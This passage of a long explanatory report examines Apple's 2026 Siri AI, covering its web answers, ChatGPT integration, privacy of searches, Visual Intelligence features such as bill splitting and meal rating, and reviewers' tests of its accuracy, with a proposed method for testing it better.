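- Otherwise, Siri judged whether ChatGPT might have a useful answer. If so, it asked for permission, sent the question and showed the reply.

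By default, Siri asked for permission each time before sending a request to ChatGPT, but users could turn this off for ordinary questions. The device also sent a few details, such as the time zone, device type and general location. If the user had no account, OpenAI could not train on the request and could store it only if the law required it. OpenAI's usual policies applied to users who signed in.

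The second route worked only if Siri detected that it needed help. In January 2025 the blogger Paul Kafasis asked Siri who had won each Super Bowl, American football's championship game. MacRumors' *Siri Gives Eagles 33 False Super Bowl Wins in Basic Knowledge Test* (2025) reports that Siri named the right winner for 20 of the 58 games (34%). When Kafasis asked about the 13th Super Bowl, Siri gave the winner of the 52nd. In his own account, One Foot Tsunami's *Not So Super, Apple* (2025), he called "Use ChatGPT" the best answer Siri had offered.

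### The solar eclipse question

One of Apple's examples for Siri AI in June 2026 was asking when and where to see the next solar eclipse. Astronomers publish eclipse dates decades ahead, so a language model may well have learned them in training, but which eclipse is next depends on when the user asks. When Apple gave the example, the next one was on August 12, 2026, and was total in parts of Greenland, Iceland and Spain. By the time Apple released Siri AI in September, the next one was on February 6, 2027, which people in parts of South America and West Africa will see as a ring.

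Apple's descriptions suggest that Siri handles the question roughly like this:

1. It decides whether to search. Apple says Siri can go to the web when it needs up-to-date information, for instance about current events, but it doesn't give an exact rule.
2. It sends the question, or part of it, to Apple's search service.
3. The service finds relevant web pages, and text from them goes into the prompt along with the question.
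4. A model on Private Cloud Compute (PCC) writes an answer.
5. Siri shows the answer. It seems to identify its sources at least some of the time, because Gizmodo's reviewer could tell that a shrimp scampi recipe came from the site Preppy Kitchen and that a summary of a basketball player's season came from Wikipedia.

"Where" is the harder part of the question. Someone in Chicago won't see the February eclipse at all, so a correct date alone could mislead them. A better answer would account for the user's location, which Apple's search service can do.

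The user can then ask a follow-up question, such as "What about the one after that?" Siri has to work out that "one" means an eclipse and search again if necessary. Techlicious tried something similar in July by asking about World Cup results. Siri answered directly, where the older version would have shown a card of web results. It also handled a follow-up about the number of red cards in the game.

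### Saved conversations

Siri AI saves these exchanges in the new Siri app, which looks much like other chatbot apps. The app keeps a record of every request and lets the user resume any of them (Intriago, 2026, *Siri App*). For example, someone could ask about the eclipse on an iPhone and continue on an iPad a week later. Users can also pin conversations they expect to need again.

Reviews differ on how long Siri keeps conversations by default. Gizmodo's reviewer wrote in July that the app deleted them after 30 days unless the user chose a year or forever. The same month, Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts on everything* described changing the setting from "Forever" to 30 days or a year. Apple may have changed the default between betas. Users can check their own setting under Keep Conversations in the Siri settings.

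Deleting a conversation doesn't delete the emails or messages that Siri used, so Siri can find the same information again. Gizmodo's reviewer noted that the second search could take longer.

### What became of the ChatGPT option

ChatGPT is still available in iOS 27, but Siri AI no longer depends on it for general questions. OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence* tells people with Siri AI to turn on the ChatGPT extension and then ask for ChatGPT explicitly. Unlike users of the older Siri, they can't turn off the confirmation step.

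Users can also switch to ChatGPT inside the Siri app by holding down the text box and tapping "Ask…" (Mendes, 2026, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*). In the June beta, neither assistant had access to the user's conversation with the other, so someone who asked Siri about the eclipse and then switched had to explain the question again. Mendes also found that the app went back to Siri whenever he closed and reopened it, and that he couldn't make ChatGPT the default.

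iGeeksBlog's *I tried using ChatGPT inside the new Siri AI app* preferred ChatGPT's own app for anything worth revisiting, because the Siri app treats conversation history differently. OpenAI says people who connect an account can save their Siri requests to their ChatGPT history.

OpenAI was unhappy with the arrangement even before iOS 27 came out. The Next Web's *Why Apple built a third-party AI system for Siri* relayed a Bloomberg report in June that OpenAI was preparing possible legal action against Apple. OpenAI had expected the 2024 deal to bring in billions of dollars in subscriptions, but said Apple had made the integration too hard to find and use. Siri AI probably makes this worse for OpenAI, since people have less reason to ask for ChatGPT when Siri can answer the question itself.

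Apple may also let other chatbots work with Siri. MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) describes code in iOS 27 that would let Anthropic's Claude appear as a Siri extension, as ChatGPT does. Apple often leaves unfinished or unused features in its code, so it may not offer this option.

### How good are the answers?

The published comparisons of Siri AI with its rivals are much smaller than a sound test, which would put hundreds of questions with known answers to each assistant and have people grade the replies without knowing which assistant wrote them. The most detailed is Stuff's *I asked Apple’s new Siri AI and ChatGPT the same 10 questions*, from July 2026. Stuff's editor, Dan Grabham, found the two assistants' answers similar on most questions and judged Siri's "generally very accurate". On a problem about when two trains would meet,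 Siri correctly answered 11:13:20, while ChatGPT first said 11:12 and then corrected itself.

Most of the ten questions don't test web answers, however. They include well-known riddles, an ethical question and a request for a poem, which a model can handle without searching. The two that most needed current information went less well:

- Asked about getting from Times Square to Coney Island, both assistants gave the subway fare as $2.90. New York had raised it to $3 in January.
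- Asked about the next day's weather for a flight to Sydney, Siri forecast clouds with a chance of drizzle, and ChatGPT forecast sun. Grabham didn't report which was right.

Ten questions are also too few to measure accuracy. An assistant that answers 90% of questions correctly would still have about a 35% chance of getting all ten right (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35).

Individual reviewers have tried many more questions, though less systematically. In *The New Siri AI*, Benjamin Mayo called Siri AI "strong at world knowledge". He turns to it first for trivia because it is good enough and quicker to reach than the ChatGPT app. iDrop News' *Siri Finally Grows Up* reports impressive replies to several fairly broad questions that Google's Gemini had already answered.

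Viticci found Apple's models weaker than the competition and couldn't see Siri AI replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond a simple factual question. This is compatible with Mayo's view, which mostly concerned simple questions. Still, Viticci predicted in MacStories in July that Siri's new chatbot abilities would seriously threaten OpenAI. He evidently expects many people to choose the assistant already on their phone over a better one they have to open separately.

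Gizmodo's reviewer used Siri AI mostly as a search tool and liked getting a scampi recipe without the website's ads. But some of the information Siri took from the web came from sites the reviewer wouldn't consider reputable. A better language model would only partly fix this, because even an accurate summary repeats the page's errors. A list of links makes people choose a site, while a single written answer is worded just as confidently whether it comes from Wikipedia or an unknown blog. Opening the source is worthwhile for questions about medicine or money.

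### Requests that need both personal data and the web

Some requests combine a personal search with a web search. For a comparison with Gemini in June, Android Authority devised a request to find the restaurant that an acquaintance recommended in a text, check whether it will be open at the weekend, and draft a calendar invitation for lunch. Like the 2024 request about Mom's flight, this needs a live lookup based on something in a message.

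Suppose the text says, "You have to try Luna, the one by the harbour." Many restaurants are called Luna, so if Siri finds the message but searches the web only for the name, it may return the opening hours of a different Luna. The name would match and the hours would be believable, so the user might not notice the mistake until they arrive and find the restaurant closed.

Searching only the user's messages or only the web is easier than combining the two. To answer "Which restaurant did she recommend?", Siri only has to find the text. If the user asks when the Luna by the harbour opens, the question already contains the detail that distinguishes it from other restaurants with that name. In the mixed request, Siri has to pick out "by the harbour" from the text and include it in the web search. It also has to account for anything that may have changed since the text was sent, such as the restaurant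 closing.

Mixed requests also increase the risk of prompt injection, because text from a web page may enter the same prompt as a private message.

### What leaves the device in a web search

To check Luna's hours, Siri has to send out something it learned from a private text. The search needs the restaurant's name and location, but not the name of the person who recommended it. Apple's *Search & Privacy*, dated October 26, 2026, says that Apple may receive and store all or part of a request when Siri goes to the web. That wording allows Siri to send only the necessary words, but doesn't guarantee that it will. A restaurant's name reveals little, but if someone asks whether they can drink alcohol with the medicine their doctor emailed about, the search may have to include the name of the drug.

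Federighi's statement in June that requests to the new system are "never stored" was too broad. Apple's promise not to keep data covers Private Cloud Compute, where the model writes the answer. The search service has its own rules. Apple says it doesn't link searches to the user's account or email address, but it uses them to improve its search models and may have outside companies process and store them.

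Two settings affect what Apple keeps. Help Apple Improve Search is in the Search settings. Improve Siri & Dictation, called Improve Siri & Apple Intelligence on some devices, is under Analytics & Improvements in the Privacy & Security settings. If the second setting is on, Apple stores questions asked through Siri even when the first is off.

The report that users can export from their device may not show these searches. Apple says the report lists requests to PCC and to extensions such as ChatGPT, but doesn't mention web searches. Someone who asks about Luna and then checks the report might see the request to PCC but not the words Siri sent to the search service.

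## Visual Intelligence on the camera and the screen

Visual Intelligence lets people use a picture to ask questions that are hard to put into words, such as what kind of plant is growing by the door or where to buy the lamp in a photo. Apple announced it three months after the June 2024 preview, so the 2026 version extends an existing feature rather than delivering a delayed one. Siri now answers questions that used to go to ChatGPT, and the feature works on more devices. It can also split a restaurant bill or rate a meal, but few reviewers have checked how accurate it is.

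### From the iPhone 16 to iOS 26

Apple (2024) announced Visual Intelligence on September 9, 2024, with the iPhone 16 Pro. Users would click and hold Camera Control, a new button on the side of the phone, and point the camera at something. They could then check a restaurant's opening hours, identify a dog's breed or add an event from a flyer to their calendar. Apple presented Google search and ChatGPT separately, as "third-party tools" for tasks like finding where to buy an item.

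Apple promised the feature for later that year and released it in December, in iOS 18.2. The first version depended heavily on other companies, and Engadget summed it up as a way to run a Google image search or ask ChatGPT about whatever was in front of the camera. In 2025, iOS 26 extended it to screenshots. MacRumors' *Here's What's New With Visual Intelligence in iOS 26* describes drawing over one object in a screenshot to search for similar pictures. The search used Google by default, though Apple also demonstrated it with the Etsy shopping app. Cassinelli's *How to use Visual Intelligence on iPhone* quotes an Apple support page on turning a flyer or invitation on the screen into a calendar event.

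### The 2026 version on each device

Apple has described what users do in more detail than what it sends to the model, so the third column is partly an inference.

| Device | What the user does | What the model receives | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone, camera | Chooses Siri mode in the Camera app and taps the shutter button | The photo and any question | An answer, plus buttons for relevant actions |
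| iPhone, screen | Takes a screenshot, then taps a button to ask, search or act | The screenshot and any question | An answer, similar images or a completed action |
| iPad | Takes a screenshot, then taps an item or circles it | The screenshot, with the item marked | The same as on the iPhone's screen |
| Mac | Presses a keyboard shortcut and selects part of the display | The selected area and any typed question | An answer in a Siri window, similar images or an action |
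| Vision Pro | Looks at something and asks about it aloud | The spoken question and an image of the object | A spoken answer |

On the iPhone, Siri mode sits alongside the Photo and Video modes. Tom's Guide's *I saw the new Siri AI in action at WWDC* describes a demonstration in which an Apple employee photographed two books. Siri recommended which one a fan of the novel *Hyperion* should read first. When asked about screen adaptations, it identified *Wool*, which became the television series *Silo*. Siri only needed the titles from the photo, and the rest could come from the model's knowledge or the web. The reviewer called the demonstration "canned".

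Siri mode works from a photo the user takes. Tom's Guide found it less capable than Gemini Live, Google's feature for talking about a live camera view, and couldn't tell whether Siri mode worked with live video. The Siri app saves the photo with the conversation, so the user can ask more about it later.

The Mac has two new shortcuts. According to Engadget's *Siri AI first look* (2026), Command-Shift-Space examines the whole screen and suggests actions, while Command-Shift-6 lets the user outline an area first. In the first beta, in June, AppleInsider found that the Mac always offered "Ask Siri" and "Image Search", with other buttons depending on the picture. The image search didn't work yet. AppleInsider also thought Siri's answers were as likely to be wrong as any chatbot's.

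Apple showed the most ambitious example on Vision Pro, its headset. The user looks at a backpack and asks, "Will this work as a carry-on for my flight in September?" Siri identifies the backpack as an REI Flash 22 and replies that it should easily work for the flight to Iceland. This combines three kinds of information:

- The image shows which backpack it is.
- The user's personal content shows where the flight is going.
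- The backpack's dimensions and the airline's baggage rules probably come from the web.

The next question is whether a pair of hiking boots will fit inside the backpack, and Siri answers that they will, but only just. This question is harder because the answer depends on the size of the boots and how the user packs them. Apple didn't explain how Siri reached this answer, and none of the reviewers quoted here tried anything similar on a Vision Pro.

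### Selecting an item or asking about the whole screen

In an ordinary request about the screen, Siri has to work out which item the user means. Suppose a web page shows a sofa, a lamp and a rug, and the user asks, "Where can I buy this?" Siri could easily choose the sofa because it is the largest. With Visual Intelligence, the user can circle the lamp to show which item they mean. They can also search for similar lamps without asking a question.

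But selecting too small an area can make the task harder. If the user circles only the lamp and leaves out the name printed below the picture, the model may have to identify the lamp from its shape.

### What ChatGPT and Google still do

The biggest change in the camera version is that the Ask button now opens Siri instead of passing the request to ChatGPT. iDrop News' *Visual Intelligence Finds Its True Home in the iOS 27 Camera App* reports this change and found the feature otherwise "virtually identical to the original in function". MacRumors' *Here's What's New With Visual Intelligence in iOS 27* also reports that complex questions no longer have to go to ChatGPT.

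In July, PhoneArena still said that ChatGPT handled harder questions. This could be true of the older version, which remains available to people who don't have Siri AI. Apple tells those users they can turn on the ChatGPT extension and ask it about an object in front of the camera.

Both versions include Google image search, and users can also search in shopping apps such as Etsy and Amazon. The choice of button affects privacy. If someone photographs a lamp in their living room and asks Siri about it, Apple analyses the picture on Private Cloud Compute. If they tap image search, the picture goes to a search provider, and Apple warns in its guide to the older version that the provider's terms and privacy policies apply.

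Much of this will be familiar to Android users. Android Authority's *Apple's new Siri camera trick is giving strong Google Lens vibes* compares Siri mode with Google Lens, Google's camera search tool.

### Splitting a restaurant bill

iOS 27 adds bill splitting through Apple Cash, Apple's service for sending money to other people. The feature works only in the US. Engadget's *How to split bills and customize passes in Apple Wallet* explains that the user needs an itemised receipt and friends who can receive Apple Cash requests. The user points the camera at the receipt, taps "Split Bill with Apple Cash", chooses the contacts and reviews the amounts before sending the requests.

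Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have dinner, and Ana pays. The receipt lists pasta for $18, steak for $36, a salad for $14 and a shared starter for $12, which comes to $80. Tax adds $8 and Ana leaves a $16 tip, so she pays $104. Tax and tip together are 30% of the food, and a fair split would be:

| Person | Own dish | Share of starter | Tax and tip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $18 | $4 | $6.60 | $28.60 |
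| Ben | $36 | $4 | $12.00 | $52.00 |
| Chloe | $14 | $4 | $5.40 | $23.40 |

Ana should therefore request $52.00 from Ben and $23.40 from Chloe. Several mistakes could change those amounts:

- Siri misreads a price. If it reads the steak as $30, Ben's share falls to $44.20 and Ana loses $7.80. She could catch this by adding up the dishes, because they would come to $74 and the receipt says $80.
- Siri or Ana assigns a dish to the wrong person. If the whole starter goes to Ana, her share rises to $39.00. The three shares still add up to $104, so checking the total wouldn't reveal the mistake.
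- The tip is missing. Restaurants often print the receipt before the customer adds a tip. If Ana splits only the printed $88, she pays the entire tip herself.
- Ana picks the wrong Ben from her contacts.

The friends could also reasonably divide the tax and tip in more than one way. If they split that $24 equally, Chloe owes $26.00 instead of $23.40. Apple doesn't explain in its announcements which method the feature uses. Engadget recommends checking taxes, tips, discounts and shared appetisers before requesting payment.

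The feature can also send money, according to MacRumors. If Ben opened it, he could select the steak and send Ana his share. A mistake would matter more here because he would be sending money immediately, whereas a friend who receives a request can question it before paying.

Engadget's article gives instructions but no test results, and Apple hasn't published figures on how often Siri reads receipts correctly. A crumpled receipt in a dim restaurant would be much harder for Siri to read than the flat, well-lit one Engadget recommends.

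### Rating a meal from a photo

When the camera recognises food, users can tap "Look Up Nutrition". AppleInsider reports that this typically names and describes the meal, then rates its nutritional value from very low to very high. It also covers protein, grains, the type of fat, sodium and how processed the food is.

Visual Intelligence doesn't appear to count calories, although MacRumors' *iPhone Camera App Gets New Mode in iOS 27* (2026) reported in June that it would. MacRumors' longer guide to the feature and Tom's Guide's *I've been testing Siri AI in iOS 27 for 3 weeks* both say that Siri doesn't give specific calorie counts. PhoneArena describes the result as a ballpark suggestion of how healthy the meal is.

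The estimate can be rough, as AppleInsider found in a test on the Mac. Visual Intelligence often didn't recognise that a picture showed food, and the user had no way to point this out. It identified a bacon naan correctly once, then got it wrong on another attempt. The same photo could give "totally different results", so AppleInsider advised running the check twice.

Running it twice can expose an unreliable answer, but two matching answers could both be wrong. A photo doesn't show how much salt or oil is in a dish, so the model probably has to estimate these from what it identifies the dish as. If it mistakes a bacon naan for a vegetable wrap, it may get the fat and sodium wrong too. The reviewer at Tom's Guide found the feature handy for quick food choices but didn't compare its ratings with known ingredients. Someone on a low-sodium diet would do better to read a label or ask the restaurant.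 Siri may be more useful for reading labels, because the information is in the picture. MacRumors lists checking ingredients for possible allergens among its uses.

These problems appeared in an early beta, and Apple may have fixed some of them before the September release. A better model could recognise naan every time, but it still couldn't determine the salt content from an image.

### Turning a flyer into calendar events

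Visual Intelligence has included adding an event from a flyer since Apple announced it. In iOS 27, users can also add several events at once from a schedule. For a single flyer, according to Tom's Guide, users take a photo, tap the information button and then tap "Add to Calendar". The phone reads the text and fills in the event details.

Dates are easy to get wrong. Suppose a flyer for a concert in 2027 says "Saturday 5/6". In the US that usually means May 6, while in Britain it means June 5. Here it must mean June 5, because May 6, 2027 is a Thursday and June 5 is a Saturday. If the phone followed its regional settings instead, an American visitor to London could end up with a calendar entry a month too early. A flyer may also give separate times for the doors and the performance.

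At Apple's demonstration in June, reviewers saw a Mac import a whole summer sports schedule from a picture into the calendar. Tom's Guide reports that the user could add every game or tell Siri to add only the home games. The second request is harder because Siri has to tell home games from away games as well as copy the dates, times and places. The demonstration was rehearsed, and neither Tom's Guide nor Engadget reported trying a schedule of their own. Events imported from a picture also wouldn't update, so if the league later moved a game, the user would have to correct the calendar by hand.

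## Tests that repeated Apple's own demonstrations

Apple chose the questions, data and devices for its June 2026 keynote. In the weeks that followed, several writers tried similar requests with their own messages, photos and files. Most of the requests worked, which is good evidence that Apple had filmed a working product. The tests are much less useful for estimating how often Siri AI fails, because they were small and the testers rarely repeated a request.

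Four of the tests covered the assistant as a whole. D. Griffin Jones repeated three of the keynote demonstrations for Cult of Mac. In SlashGear's *We Tried The New Siri Beta*, Wirth (2026) based his questions on both the 2024 and the 2026 demonstrations. Nick Heer of Pixel Envy used a demonstration from 2010. According to Six Colors' *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (2026), the technology writer David Pogue gave the released version 125 requests.

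| Test | Date | Software and device | Requests | Tester's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cult of Mac | Mid-June 2026 | First iOS 27 developer beta; iPhone and Mac | Three keynote demonstrations, plus a week of everyday questions | Nearly always as good as Apple's examples |
| Pixel Envy | June 2026 | First iOS 27 developer beta; iPhone | Five from 2010, plus follow-ups | "Almost as good as the original 2010 demo" |
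| Wirth | June 30, 2026 | Developer beta; iPhone and iPad | Open-ended | "Effectively on par" with the 2024 demonstration |
| Pogue | Mid-September 2026 | Released iOS 27; iPhone | 125 | "A life changer" |

### The 2026 keynote with someone else's data

Apple filmed the 2026 demonstrations more openly than the disputed one from 2024. Pogue (2026) noted in *Today, Apple Fixed Siri* that a split screen showed a real phone in the presenter's hand and that Apple left in the long pauses while Siri worked.

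In one demonstration, Mike Rockwell asked, "When's that Suki Waterhouse show in SF?" Jones started with a more open question, "Where is Alice Merton playing live?" Siri replied that Merton had no dates scheduled in the United States and had last performed on a European tour in March. Jones hadn't asked about the United States, and Merton's website listed a German festival on June 23, which ChatGPT also missed.

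Jones then copied Apple's wording and asked, "When's that Phoebe Bridgers show in Detroit?" Siri found the concert, explained how to get tickets and set a reminder for the ticket lottery. It also distinguished the general presale from the artist's own. Apple's wording is easier than that of the first attempt because it names the city and implies that there is a show, so Siri has to find only one event.

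In the second demonstration, Justin Titi planned a menu for a World Cup party. Jones planned one for a baseball game between Cleveland and Cincinnati instead, and Siri suggested suitable local dishes, such as pierogies and Cincinnati chili. It correctly identified the dessert he had made for an earlier party, but said he had made it six years earlier instead of the previous month. Its shopping list included ground beef for the chili but no beans, tomato sauce or onions. Jones didn't report trying Titi's last step, texting the menu to a group chat, which was the only one that would have been hard to undo.

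The third demonstration went best. On the Mac, Titi had asked Siri to compare several building plans, looked into an electrical problem his son had mentioned, and had Siri draft an email. Jones gave Siri two computer brochures from the 1980s, and it compared the machines in a table. It also found an email exchange from more than a year earlier about failing capacitors in old computers, explained the fault, citing sources, and drafted a message to the reader who had written to Jones.

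Jones also tried a fourth keynote demonstration, in which Rockwell had asked Siri where a photo on Instagram was taken. When Jones did the same, Siri mistook a sports arena in Athens, Ohio, for an art museum in Athens, Georgia. He listed this test separately among his misses. The error weakens the case that Siri can interpret pictures on the screen, since the Instagram question was one of the main examples of that ability.

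Siri also got some of Jones's everyday questions wrong. He asked how many computers were in his collection spreadsheet, which lists 49. Siri said two, and named two that he no longer owned. It also gave the wrong hosts for a podcast because it confused two shows with similar names. In these cases Siri didn't say that it couldn't find the right answer, but Jones noted that it always cited its sources, so users could check.

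Apple also demonstrated Siri AI to journalists in person. Lance Ulanoff's *I tried Siri AI on the iPhone, Mac, and iPad* (TechRadar, 2026) describes a session at Apple's headquarters in which Siri was asked about a podcast "our sister recommended recently". Siri found a casual mention of a Sherlock Holmes podcast in Messages, and opened the podcast app when told to "Play it." This is almost exactly the podcast request from 2024, which independent testers had completed only in separate halves. But Apple ran this session itself, presumably with messages it had prepared.

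### Questions modelled on the 2024 preview

Wirth let both devices finish indexing before judging Siri, which made the test fairer. Siri then identified his Japanese homework by translating his conversation with his tutor. It told him when he had sold a device online and for how much. When he asked whether he had been to the place that inspired the film *Spirited Away*, it showed photos from his trip to Taiwan.

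These requests are harder than Apple's in one respect. The homework question combines a search with a translation, and the film question doesn't include the place's name. Another answer was less certain, because Siri recognised a keyboard in Wirth's photos and guessed from them when he had bought it. The earliest photo may have been taken weeks after the purchase.

Wirth's "effectively on par" describes what Siri could do when it worked. He also saw "plenty of non sequitur answers, misunderstandings, and bugs", but assumed Apple would fix most or all of them by September. That is a reasonable way to judge a beta's potential, but it leaves out reliability, and poor reliability was the main reason Apple delayed the 2024 version.

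### Siri's 2010 demonstration

Siri's makers demonstrated it in 2010, before Apple bought their company. Heer had tried the same requests on Apple's Siri in 2018, so his results for Pixel Envy cover a much longer period than the other tests.

- Asked for a romantic Italian restaurant near his office, Siri AI answered flawlessly. Earlier versions had always stumbled over "near my office".
- Asked for a table for two at a particular restaurant, it couldn't book one. On some attempts it offered to add the dinner to his calendar or call the restaurant. On others it added the dinner without asking first, and then offered to call.
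- Asked where a film was showing in 3D IMAX, it found one cinema showing it in 3D and another showing it in 2D IMAX. Heer thought it should have said that no cinema nearby offered both.
- Asked what was happening at the weekend and then "how about San Francisco?", it understood the follow-up and listed events there.
- Told "Take me drunk I'm home", it gave him directions to his house.

Siri AI understood nearly everything, but Heer couldn't book a table or buy a cinema ticket through it. In 2018, Siri had at least once prompted him to reserve through the booking service OpenTable.

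Heer repeated the restaurant request in the same words and got two different results, one of which changed his calendar. A tester who asked only once would have missed the inconsistency.

### Pogue's 125 requests

Pogue's test was by far the largest of the four and the only one run on the released software. His requests ranged from "What's my driver's license number?" to "What are people waiting on me for?" The first has one correct answer, which he could check against his license. The second is harder to score, because Siri could list three real obligations and miss a fourth that Pogue had also forgotten.

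The summaries of the test don't include the number of successes. Jason Snell, who linked to the full list on Six Colors, mentions "some surprising successes and a few failures". If "a few" means between three and ten, Siri succeeded on 92% to 98% of the requests, but that is only a guess from Snell's wording. Pogue sums up the new Siri as "so much better than you think" in *A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (2026).

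Snell thought the failures showed that Apple needed to connect Siri to more apps, including Health. Users in the MacRumors forum thread on Siri's data sources had already found that Siri didn't seem able to read health or workout data in the first beta. This gap apparently lasted from June until the release, and it would prevent Siri from answering even a simple question about last week's exercise.

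Pogue followed the test with a log of his requests over about 24 hours, including a trip to a festival in Austin. Of the 14 he lists up to the end of dinner on the second day, 12 seem to have worked:

- Siri gave the flight number and departure time when he asked from his watch, "what time's the flight again?"
- It found his hotel loyalty number while he stood at the front desk.
- It named the barbecue restaurant he had visited on an earlier trip, based on his photos.
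- It sent a photo to his wife when he said, "Send this to Nicki."

The last of these is similar to the 2024 request to send barbecue photos to Malia, but easier because the photo was already in front of him.

The two failures count equally in a simple tally, but they affected Pogue differently. Siri couldn't find a photo of him with Tim Cook, Apple's longtime chief executive, probably because he had never named Cook in his photo library. It told him so, and he tried another search. When he asked for the closest food, Siri sent him on a walk through the heat to a vending machine inside a locked federal building.

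Pogue says he picked a hectic day to show Siri's potential, so 12 out of 14 isn't a measure of its normal success rate. He was also enthusiastic from the start, declaring Siri fixed in an article published on the day of the June keynote, before he could have used it for long, if at all.

### Simple tasks after the release

Nobody seems to have published a larger test since Pogue's. The accounts from late September to November are mostly diaries and impressions, but they include commands too routine for a keynote.

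Several everyday commands got worse with the new Siri. davep (2026), in *Siri is broken*, a blog post published ten days after the release, describes using an Apple Watch mainly for timers and reminders. These had been almost instant, but now took up to about 20 seconds and failed more often than not. Heer (2026), in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, called the software "really capable" but found that it took several seconds to pause audio. podfeet (2026), in *Siri Successes and Failures*, reported waits of 5 to 10 seconds before Siri passed on a command to open the garage door.

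podfeet's October log also has some of the best evidence that Siri can find old material. Asked about a donation to the makers of an app called Blip, Siri found a thank-you email from July 2025 and a completed reminder from the same week. That was 15 months earlier, and summer testers had found Siri much weaker with old information. Call Context worked too. While podfeet was phoning a hotel in Las Vegas, the iPhone displayed the confirmation number from an email.

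Other requests worked on some days and not on others, and podfeet couldn't find a pattern. Siri usually sent podfeet's messages through the Telegram app, but sometimes replied that it couldn't "send a Telegram". It usually created reminders during walks, but sometimes required podfeet to unlock the iPhone first.

In *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, Persaud (2026) had a similar experience in November. With a holiday booking open on the screen, she asked about transport from the airport, and Siri found a friend's message confirming that the transfer was free. At other times Siri appeared, listened to her question and went silent, often enough for her to call it a trend. Persaud still preferred Gemini, partly because it was better at identifying which device she was talking to. In *Siri AI beats Gemini at the thing that matters most*, Singh (2026) had expected Gemini to win easily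 but found that Siri AI fitted more naturally into his routine, largely because it worked better with his other apps.

A test built from Apple's demonstrations would miss most of these failures. Someone who uses Siri mainly for timers could reasonably think the new version is worse, even if all of Pogue's results are accurate.

### How much the tests prove

The success rate that Willison quoted for the delayed features, two-thirds to 80%, is a useful benchmark for these results. An assistant that succeeded 80% of the time would still get through three demonstrations in a row about half the time:

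0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

Three good results therefore aren't enough to tell Siri AI apart from the version that Apple judged unfit to release. Jones's other questions provide more evidence, but he chose which ones to report, and Siri AI failed several of them.

Pogue's test is large enough to make that distinction. If Siri got 90% of 125 randomly chosen requests right, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points:

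1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 125) ≈ 0.05

The true rate would then probably be between 85% and 95%, clearly above the old 80%. But this calculation is valid only for a random sample of what people ask Siri, and Pogue chose his requests after using the beta all summer. By then he probably had a good idea of what Siri could do. Testing more requests chosen the same way wouldn't solve this problem.

The results also depend on the data, because each tester used one person's phone, and phones differ in how much mail they hold and which apps their owners use. Pogue, for example, keeps useful numbers in Apple's Notes app, where Siri can find them. Gizmodo's reviewer and Viticci both spent about a month with the beta and came away with very different opinions of its personal context. Both could be right about their own data, but nobody else can check because reviewers can't publish their private mail.

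Early tests may also have understated Siri's abilities. Jones published his results after about a week with the beta, and *Siri AI Hands On* reported that indexing took longer than that. An incomplete index could explain some of his failed personal searches, but not the mistake about the photo from Athens.

### A better test

Testers have used better methods on Siri before. In 2018 the investment firm Loup Ventures asked it 800 questions in five categories and scored each reply twice, once for whether Siri understood the question and once for whether the answer was correct. MacRumors (2018) reported that Siri understood 99% of the questions but answered only 78.5% correctly. The separate scores showed that Siri had understood most of the questions it got wrong, which a single score would not have shown.

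Paul Kafasis's Super Bowl test was smaller but easier to check. He used a fixed list of questions, compared the answers with two reference sources, stated his software version and published every reply on One Foot Tsunami. He also repeated some questions on two other versions of Apple's software and got the same wrong answers. From the full list, readers could see that Siri had credited the Philadelphia Eagles with 33 wins they never had.

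Neither test involved private data, which is where Siri AI is supposed to be strongest. A tester could get around this by inventing a person and filling a phone with several years of that person's emails, messages, photos and appointments. The tester would then know every correct answer and could publish the data. It should include traps, such as these:

| Request | What the data contains | Correct response | Likely mistake |
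|---|---|---|---|
| "When is Mom's flight landing?" | A booking, and a later text about a changed flight | The live arrival time of the new flight | The original flight |
| "What did I pay the dentist in May?" | A dentist's bill from March, but none from May | Siri says it can't find one | The amount from March |
| "Send the beach photos to Ben" | Two contacts called Ben | Siri asks which one | It picks one |
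| "How many computers are in my spreadsheet?" | A list of 49 | 49 | A count of only part of the list |
| "Set a timer for eight minutes" | Nothing relevant | The timer starts at once | A long wait or no reply |

The dentist question has no answer. A test needs some requests like this so that an assistant that always guesses doesn't have an advantage over one that says when it found nothing. Techlicious reported in July that Siri did say when it found nothing and hadn't yet been caught inventing an answer, but Jones's spreadsheet shows that Siri can also be wrong without warning.

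Scoring should penalize wrong answers more than refusals. Suppose two assistants each get 80 of 100 requests right. The first refuses 18 and gets 2 wrong, and the second refuses 2 and gets 18 wrong. Both score 80% on a simple count. If the scoring deducts two points for each wrong answer and nothing for a mistaken refusal, the first scores 76 and the second scores 44. The two-point penalty is arbitrary, and it should probably be higher for an error like sending a photo to a stranger.

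The tester should also make each request several times, each time in a new conversation. An assistant that always succeeds on 90 of 100 requests and always fails on the other 10 has the same average as one that succeeds nine times out of ten on every request. The first is much more useful because people can learn which requests to avoid, which they couldn't do with podfeet's Telegram messages.

These tests can be done without a laboratory, and running a hundred requests five times each, at a minute per run, would take a little over eight hours. The tester would have to wait for indexing to finish first, and should use both an older and a newer iPhone because they run different on-device models. Keeping some requests unpublished would prevent Apple from tuning Siri to the whole list.

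Invented data would still be tidier than a real person's, with fewer duplicates and less junk mail. Volunteers could compensate by using the history in the Siri app, as Pogue did for his log. If they chose a week in advance and marked every request from that week as right, wrong or refused, the results would cover routine requests, such as setting timers, as well as questions about flights.

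## Who can use Siri AI, and what buyers of earlier iPhones received

Siri AI runs on every device that Apple named in June 2024. Someone who bought an iPhone 15 Pro that month because of the preview can now use Siri AI at no extra cost, unless they live in China or the EU or use a language that it doesn't support yet. Many people who bought iPhones in the US while Apple was promoting the missing features can also claim part of a $250 million settlement, probably at least $61 per phone.

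### Devices, then and now

In 2024 Apple required an iPhone 15 Pro, or an iPad or Mac with an M1 chip. Apple's June 2026 list of supported devices keeps that minimum and adds two kinds of device.

| | Promised in June 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max | The same, plus iPhone 16 models and later |
| iPad and Mac | M1 or later | The same, plus the iPad mini with an A17 Pro chip |
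| Other devices | None | Vision Pro, and recent Apple Watches with a suitable iPhone nearby |
| Languages | US English, with others over the next year | English, French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish |
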